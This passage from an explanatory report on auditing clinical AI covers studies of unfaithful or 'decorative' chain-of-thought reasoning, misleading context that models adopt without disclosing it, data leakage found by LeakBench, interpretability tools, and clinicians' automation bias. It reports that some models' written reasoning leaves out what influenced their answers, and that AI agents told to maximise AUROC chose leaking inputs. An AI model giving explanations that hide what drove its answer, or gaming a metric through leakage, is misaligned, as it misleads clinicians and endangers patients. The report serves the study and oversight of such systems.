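*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question. One question asked which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide, the correct answer. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease that develops over years at high altitude, but the model still reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again.

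This was the usual pattern. The table covers edits that changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed the severity of a condition.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% | 89.5% |
| Total | 80.5% | 19.5% | 100% |

Giving the same answer after a question is edited is often not an error. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that in 98.5% of them the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. For example, a broken wrist needs much the same treatment at age 40 as at age 50. The model's written reasoning is more worrying, because a doctor who read the passage about mountain sickness would believe that the model had considered this patient's illness, when it had written about a different one.

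A model might also account for a change without repeating the new word. Xu and colleagues checked this by having another language model judge the meaning of each text, and the figure rose only from 72.9% to 74.3%. But a text can leave out a detail because it makes no difference to the answer, as a busy doctor's notes would.

Two further tests suggest that the models made little use of their written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted steps or replaced key words, then had each model continue from the altered version. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning, and typically did just as well. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reasoning misdescribes how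 the model reached its answer.

The 72.9% comes only from the 11 small open models, which have 7 to 14 billion weights, because the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions were also public, so the models may have memorised the original answers. Larger models may be less likely to miss the edits to a question, but these results can't show whether they are.

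### Influence that the text does not mention

Tests with hints assume that faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) rejects that assumption. It argues that a written explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

In the first test, models answered the same questions many times, with a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model left this hint out of its explanation only to save space, some of its attempts should mention it. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts did so was close to 90%, but for two other small models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for any of the three. A doctor normally sees one explanation,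 so a mention in another attempt is of little use to them.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint but that never mentioned it, and attached it to the same question without the hint. The effect that passes through the text is

p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c),

where p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning that the model wrote for that question, and cₕ is the reasoning it wrote with the hint present. If the probability is 10% with the ordinary reasoning and 40% with the substitute, the text has carried 30 percentage points of the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning had helped to produce the answer, so it was not just a story that the model added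 afterwards.

This is a good reply to anyone who says written reasoning never affects the answer. It is less reassuring for a doctor, who would read a one-sided argument for the wrong answer without learning what had biased it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous in medicine.

All these findings might apply less to hard problems. On one view, a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, so the text is part of the calculation. Exam questions that a model can answer without written steps are a poor test of this view. Written reasoning may therefore be more faithful in a complicated case than in a routine one, but a hospital would have to test that on its own cases.

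A doctor can check the claims in an explanation, however the program produced it. If the explanation cites a potassium result of 6.1, the doctor can look up the result, and if it applies a guideline, a pharmacist can judge whether the guideline fits. These checks can expose a bad argument, but they can't reveal influences on the answer that the explanation leaves out.

### Newer models and hidden reasoning

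Models trained to reason at length before they answer seem to mention hints more often. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, which has this training, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. *Lie to Me* (2026) cautions that the comparison used only one type of hint, which relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger medical test, with 8,627 questions. They tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. They added one misleading sentence to each question, either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they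 checked what the models disclosed.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a made-up claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Final response did not mention the made-up claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Final response did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 did better than the other two, but a single unsupported sentence still led it to the wrong option about half the time. Such sentences occur in real records. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history.

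The table describes the response a user sees. Users can also read the two open models' full reasoning, which mentioned the misleading sentence 81% to 98% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning of their leading models, so a doctor using one of those models sees only the less informative response.

Not mentioning a bare assertion doesn't make a response trustworthy. Between 61% and 88% of the responses that didn't mention one had adopted the wrong answer. Among responses that didn't mention a made-up claim, the figure was only 2% to 15%, since models that did not use the claim usually did not mention it.

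Linzmayer and Elhadad then asked a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, to pick out the answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean answers. It caught 46% of the corrupted answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, and at most 18% when it read only the final responses. When they also gave it a description of the typical warning signs, the figures rose to 78% and 32%. They had written the description from the same data, so the higher figures are probably optimistic, but the full reasoning was much more useful with or without it.

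Hospitals that buy a language model for diagnosis therefore have good reason to ask for a contract that gives them its full reasoning, or to consider an open model that supplies it. Staff who can't get the reasoning can still run the hint test. They can add a wrong working diagnosis to copies of old records, then count how often the program adopts it and how often the response mentions it. They should vary the supposed source of the diagnosis, because a bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 4 percentage points when attributed to the patient and by 71 when attributed to an authority.

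## What can specialist programmers find that other staff cannot?

A program's own explanation may leave out the cause of an error, so a hospital sometimes needs people who can trace the error through the software. The cause may be in the data feed that brings patients' results to the program, in the code, in the training data, or in the model's weights. A hospital can inspect its own data feed, but it usually needs the maker's cooperation to inspect the rest.

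### The data feed

Before a sepsis program can use a blood result, the laboratory's computer has to send it to the patient's record, and other software has to copy it into the program's input. Programmers test this route by comparing the laboratory's original results for some recent patients with the numbers that reached the program. They also plot a few weeks of inputs, because many faults that can't be seen in a single value are obvious in a plot of a thousand.

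Units are easy to get wrong. A lactate result of 2 millimoles per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre. If a new analyser sends milligrams to a program designed for millimoles, a healthy patient will appear critically ill. The nurse sees a normal result and an alarming score, but nothing to show how the two are connected.

Missing values are harder to notice, because programs often replace them with a typical value. Suppose the laboratory renames its lactate test and the software that copies results doesn't recognise the new name. The program then uses a typical lactate value for every patient, and its scores for the sickest patients are too low, but no error message appears. A daily count of missing results would show a jump on the day of the change.

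A program can also receive the wrong scans. One CT examination may produce several sets of images, with thick or thin slices, and a routing rule uses their labels to pick the set for the program. If someone relabels the sets, the rule may send the wrong one. In Toronto, silent running revealed that the kidney program was failing, but somebody had to compare the files to find that their format was the cause.

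Diagnosis codes can differ between hospitals, so a program may receive codes that were not in its training data. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, created artificial records from a hospital where 16.8% of cases had such codes. Among those cases, two models had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.49, about the same as guessing. Sending those cases to a person instead raised a third model's AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.76, so the overall figure gave little sign of the problem.

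The researchers had designed the artificial cases to be unpredictable. In real records from 12 Chinese hospitals, the AUROC among cases with unfamiliar codes was still 0.84 to 0.96. An unfamiliar code is therefore a reason to check the program's accuracy in those patients, but it doesn't prove that the program fails.

### The code and its history

Programmers who can see the source code look for instructions that could produce a wrong result. They also read the version history to see who made each change and whether anyone tested it. The best-known medical example of such errors is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer that used no AI and was made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when the company had installed only eleven of the machines.

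A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, building on code from an older machine, and left very little documentation. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to guard against a dangerous beam. AECL did not keep all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Yet AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

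The machine could produce electrons for shallow tumours or X-rays for deeper ones. On March 21, 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" when she meant "e". She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return until the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received far too low a dose. She pressed the key to continue, as operators normally did after a pause. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident.

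AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service. According to Leveson and Turner, he and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, worked together until they could reproduce the message. It appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer who called the next day had not managed to reproduce it, and the company succeeded only after Hager explained how fast to type. Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* reprints his one-paragraph instructions,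 which end with a dose of about 25,000 rads.

Hager did this without the source code, but the code shows why speed mattered. One part of the program read the type of treatment, chose the beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. If the operator made a correction during that time, this part could miss it. Another part, running simultaneously, registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired with X-ray settings and the turntable in the wrong position for them, and the software apparently had no check for such a mismatch.

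The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that its fuses kept blowing when new students used it, and traced this to their unusual ways of editing. The machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so nobody was hurt and nobody had recognised the bug. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared some of their code, which he could have learned from a good version history.

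Other hospitals had less success. In Yakima, Washington, staff suspected that the machine had burned a patient in December 1985, but AECL replied that this was impossible. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. They had good physics support, but they had no means of investigating the machine further and did not know that other hospitals had reported overdoses.

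Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like this one are unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as ones that fail to cover a particular situation. Reviewers of a diagnostic program should therefore also ask what it is meant to do when, for example, a blood result arrives late or a scan is incomplete.

### Information from the future

A model can also learn from information that won't exist when doctors use the model. For example, developers who want to predict at admission which patients will die might include the length of each past patient's stay among the inputs. The model will do well in tests on old records but badly on the ward, where nobody yet knows how long a new patient will stay. Researchers call this leakage. Other staff rarely suspect it because the main sign of it is an excellent test result.

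Bao and colleagues designed LeakBench to test AI agents that build risk models, but a programmer could use the same method on a model built by people:

1. Set the moment at which the program has to make its prediction.
2. Record when each input becomes available, and reject any that arrives later.
3. If an input combines several others, reject it if any of them arrives too late or if its origin is undeclared.
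4. Refit the model without the rejected inputs and compare the results.

They tried this on 430,731 admissions in MIMIC-IV, predicting death in hospital from what was known 24 hours after admission. Late laboratory results, procedures and length of stay all leaked information from after that point, which raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

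Leaked information can raise the PPV much more than the AUROC because so few of these patients died, about 2%, or 20 in 1,000. A model that flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 survivors has a PPV of 14%. If leaked information cuts the false alerts from 98 to 10, the specificity rises only from 90% to 99%, but the PPV rises to 62%. A hospital that asked a vendor only for the AUROC could easily miss leakage on this scale.

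A check based on timing can catch leaks that a check of input names misses. Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns in artificial records, changing "length of stay" to "severity index", for example. A filter that relied on a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten tests before the renaming and in none afterward, while the timing check still caught it every time.

AI agents make these checks more urgent. In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose leaking inputs in all ten runs when told to maximise the AUROC, but in none of ten runs when told to predict at admission. A Claude agent avoided the leak under both instructions. Data staff who use an agent to build a model should therefore tell it the prediction time, and still check the result.

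Bao and colleagues have not yet compared LeakBench's results with independent experts' judgments, and clinicians have not independently confirmed its labels for which inputs were available in time. The researchers themselves set the pass marks for its other checks, such as calibration. LeakBench also relies on what developers declare about an input's origin, so a false declaration would pass.

Checking only when data entered the record would not have exposed the first Epic Sepsis Model's apparent reliance on doctors' suspicions. A past antibiotic order can reflect a doctor's suspicion, but it is already in the record when the program makes its prediction, so it isn't leakage in the sense of using later information.

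### Reading a model's internal activity

When a neural network processes a note or a scan, each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as its activity. Specialists can't simply read the list, because one number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, give the quantity that its training makes as small as possible:

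Σ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z).

Here h is the model's activity at one word or part of a word, z is the list of feature values, and ĥ is the activity rebuilt from those features. The first term measures the reconstruction error, summed over the text. Ω(z) is a penalty for using too many features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activity has two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. Feature A stands for the direction (1, 0), B for (0, 1) and C for (0.6, 0.8). Setting A to 3 and B to 4 rebuilds the activity exactly, and so does setting C to 5. If the penalty is the sum of the feature values and λ is 0.1, the weighted penalty is 0.7 for A and B and 0.5 for C, so training favours C. If C is active mainly in notes about kidney failure, people might name it "kidney failure". They can then remove it and see whether the model's answer changes.

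Real autoencoders are much larger, and many use a fixed limit on active features instead of a penalty. Mu and Chen allowed 64 of 8,192 features to be active at a time. They studied two language models that use an intensive-care discharge note to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. A general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labeled the features. Some represented formatting or the marks left when hospitals remove names from records, neither of which is a sign of illness.

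The researchers suppressed these features while training the prediction models further. In one version, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. But just deleting the unwanted text raised it to 0.855, so the autoencoder was more useful for showing what the model relied on than for improving its accuracy. All the notes came from one institution, and no clinicians checked the labels.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched each of 11 open language models for features that distinguished 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory disorders. They used the diagnosis codes that trained staff had assigned to 8,617 discharge notes, rather than automatic labels. The best single features had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in Gemma models. Most features stayed inactive when the models read only the name of a disease, which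 suggests that they responded to the whole clinical story. However, the groups are too broad for an auditor to check whether a model has confused a heart attack with a blood clot in the lung.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images and two image models. With only ten features, one model's AUROC on tasks such as recognising anatomy fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, which is 87.8% of its original value. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the ten features kept roughly 73% of the model's advantage over guessing.

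A language model that can read images described the 100 most coherent features from each of two image models. A separate copy then picked the right description from five options for 83 features from one model and 70 from the other, where guessing would get about 20 right per model. The descriptions covered the type of scan, the body part and the patient's demographics. Such descriptions could help auditors look for shortcuts, but the study used only images of normal anatomy, so it doesn't show whether the method can find features for disease.

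### When rewording a question changes the answer

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) traced a visible fault to a feature inside a model. They asked models the same yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray in different words, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", and called any change of answer a flip.

The benchmark contains 26,850 questions about X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and GPT-5-mini kept the 92,856 rewordings it classified as having the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. A second model gave the same classification in 458 of 500 cases, but no panel of clinicians formally reviewed the classifications.

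On the American X-rays, 36.8% of rewordings caused a flip in a radiology model called RadFM, compared with 6.7% in Google's MedGemma-4B. The lowest figure, 3.3%, came from a version of MedGemma-4B that the researchers had retrained, but that version was only 40% accurate on the Spanish X-rays. Small changes of framing, such as asking whether there is "any sign of" a disease, caused many more flips than replacing a word with a synonym.

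A hospital that looked only at accuracy could miss that rewording a prompt can change a system's answers. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost (2026)*, rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers that four systems gave about microscope slides. There was no detectable loss of average accuracy, because new correct answers offset the new errors.

Consistency can also be a bad sign. MedGemma-27B flipped less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave the same answer to 85% of questions, compared with 66% for the smaller one. The larger model may have been relying more on the wording of the question and less on the X-ray.

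To find out why rewording a question flipped the model's answer, the researchers collected 158 clear cases from MedGemma-4B. They applied a sparse autoencoder to layer 17, halfway through the model, and compared the features for the original and reworded questions. Feature 3818 was usually among those that changed most. In one case, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", although both ask about fluid around the lung. The feature's value rose from 0 to 268 with the rewording.

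They then subtracted the feature's change from the model's activity on each reworded question and let the model finish its calculation. On average, this recovered 45% of the shift between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. The feature was therefore only part of the cause of the flips.

Finally, they set the feature to zero for every question. They also tried converting questions to one standard wording, which requires no access to the model's internals. The table covers 4,407 questions and counts a question if any of its rewordings caused a flip, so its rates are higher than the rates for single rewordings.

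| Change | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting feature 3818 to zero removed flips from about 210 questions but made about 57 more answers wrong. Doing the same to another feature of similar strength barely changed the flip rate, so the effect was specific to feature 3818. For a hospital, converting questions to standard wording is probably the better remedy. The model ran without randomness, so it would always give the same answer to the same question about the same image. The flips that remained after conversion therefore suggest that the software missed some rewordings. A menu of fixed questions would avoid that problem, though the answers could still be consistently wrong.

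### What these tools still miss

Feature 3818 also shows how hard it is to work out what a feature represents. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan concluded that it responds to formal wording, and reported values of 0 to 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?" In a companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models (2026)*, they reported a value of 296 for a question of that form and concluded that the feature distinguishes asking whether a disease is present from asking whether a doctor can rule it out. Neither conclusion explains the example about fluid around the lung, since both questions in that example are fairly formal and both ask whether fluid is present.

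Finding the feature also did not show the best place to repair the model. When the researchers trained small sets of added weights in different layers, changing the early layers made the model's answers more consistent than changing those around layer 17. Training only for consistency taught the model to answer yes to every question, so the researchers had to reward correct answers as well.

An autoencoder usually covers one layer, but a fault may involve several. The autoencoders that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for most of the Gemma models did not work in the last layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which simpler statistical methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. All this work requires access to the model's weights, or at least its internal activity. Sadanandan and Behzadan could count flips in GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5,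 but they could not look inside them for the cause.

Even researchers with full access are cautious. Mu and Chen describe their method as a research tool that is not ready for clinical use, and Sadanandan and Behzadan present their work on feature 3818 as a case study that does not fully explain why MedGemma-4B's answers change. Hospitals have less access and fewer specialists, so they should use internal features to decide what to test next, not to declare a program safe.

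### Clinical computing teams

Several of the hospital investigations described so far came from large academic centres, such as those in Toronto, Stanford and Michigan, and the Mayo Clinic has its own team for monitoring programs after launch. Few people have all the skills the work needs. It takes someone who knows how laboratory results and images travel through the hospital, someone who can read code and test models, and a clinician who can judge whether an odd result could harm a patient.

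*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation (2026)* proposes a team for European hospitals that build their own programs. The team would include AI developers, data scientists, IT staff, clinicians, and specialists in quality and regulation, though one person may fill several roles. The proposal is based partly on four workshops with hospital staff, officials and others, so it describes a recommended team rather than the staff most hospitals have.

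A team of specialist programmers also has to know the technical standards for medical devices. ISO 14971 covers risk management, ISO 13485 covers quality management, and IEC 62304 requires a planned and documented process for developing software. These standards address weaknesses that contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, including missing documentation and a safety analysis that ignored programming errors. A hospital that buys software rather than developing it can still use the standards by asking the vendor for the records they require.

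The clinician on the team could be one of the clinical champions whom Misra and colleagues recommend, who typically start work at least two years before a program goes live. General experience in hospital computing may not be enough, because a fault in a program that reads eye scans may make sense only to someone who knows eye disease.

Relying on one or two specialist programmers is risky. The Therac-25's programmer left AECL in 1986, and in a later lawsuit none of the employees questioned could describe his education or experience. Leveson and Turner think the software problems might have taken even longer to understand without Hager's work in Tyler. A hospital can reduce this dependence by having a second person review every change and by keeping the test cases for each fault it finds. Staff should also write down how to reproduce the fault, as Hager did, so that someone else can repeat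 the test after the next update.

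## Do clinicians notice when the program is wrong?

Even a program that specialists have examined will be wrong about some patients, and hospitals usually rely on the doctor who reads its answer to catch the error. In experiments, doctors catch some errors, but wrong advice also leads many of them to misdiagnose patients they would have diagnosed correctly on their own.

### The doctor as the last safeguard

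The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review a program's output before anyone acts on it (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician "the final filter".

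To catch an error by the program, a doctor needs time to look at the case, an opinion formed without the program, and some sign that this particular answer deserves doubt. That sign is often missing because right and wrong scores look the same on the screen. According to a 2026 article summarised in Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, doctors also need the authority to challenge the program and a practical way to intervene.

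Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly, especially one that is nearly always right. For example, a doctor with automation bias may accept the program's diagnosis of pneumonia despite seeing a normal temperature, while a complacent doctor may not look at the temperature. AHRQ also says that automation bias is worse under time pressure. This is a problem for hospitals because they often buy these programs to save time, and they would lose much of that saving if doctors checked every answer thoroughly.

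### Deliberately biased programs

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an early test in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants and showed them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

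The clinicians judged the first two cases without a program, to measure their baseline accuracy. They saw a program's predictions for six others, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

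| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The researchers had made the heatmaps for the biased models highlight features that obviously had nothing to do with the illness, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped slightly, but even the upper limit would not make up for the loss.

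Most of the loss was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Better training might have helped them.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources.

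Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

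Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The physicians who received planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

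Both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If the averages cover all six, the loss on the three altered cases was probably about twice the overall gap. Not all of the gap is automation bias, though. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so a physician who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below that group. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians with their own unaided performance, which is better evidence that wrong advice does harm.

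Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
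|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did best, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch errors would have to make sure that they review the program's answers, rather than leaving this to the most junior doctor on the night shift.

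### A traffic light beside the answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues then tested whether a warning could supply the missing sign of doubt. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

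The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different companies. According to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three models were fully confident. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the models gave 95%, 80% and 65%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

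The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial can't show which part of the intervention helped, because the physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together. Telling them that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong might have been enough. To separate the two effects, a trial would need one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another that saw only the light.

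A traffic light may also work less well on a ward. According to the registration, one of the three models rating the advice was to be GPT-5.1, the same model that gave it. A model may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted into its answer but miss one it made itself. The other two models might miss it too, because language models often make the same mistakes.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

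Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a list of five ranked diagnoses with brief justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

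The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
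| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's errors about as often as those who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of their advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

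The researchers checked for this in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. However, the reasoning had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this second check discards the cases where the format could matter most, but those are also the cases where some radiologists received the right diagnosis and others did not.

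*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors. Biased answers greatly reduced the improvement, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it.

Few other studies address this question. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made doctors safer, for example by including cases that the program had misread. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

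In one of the two studies that found harm, the program was deliberately made to misread some cases, and clinicians went along with it in 86% of them. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy. The two studies that found a benefit used designs meant to prevent automation bias. One made the advice harder to accept quickly, and the other presented explanations supporting opposite conclusions.

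Much of the apparent conflict between Jabbour's result and Spitzer's comes from what the researchers measured. An explanation can raise average accuracy by persuading doctors to accept advice that is usually right. In Jabbour's experiment too, accuracy was slightly higher when the ordinary model came with heatmaps. To learn whether explanations protect patients from errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the program was wrong. In those cases, neither heatmaps nor written reasoning was clearly better than the answer alone. There is little reason to expect an explanation to help when it leaves out what produced the answer.

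The two experiments also involved different kinds of error. Jabbour's biased models repeated the same fault, while GPT-4's mistakes varied from case to case. A doctor who sees many patients could eventually notice that a program rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80, but three cases are too few for that.

### Doctors who reject good advice

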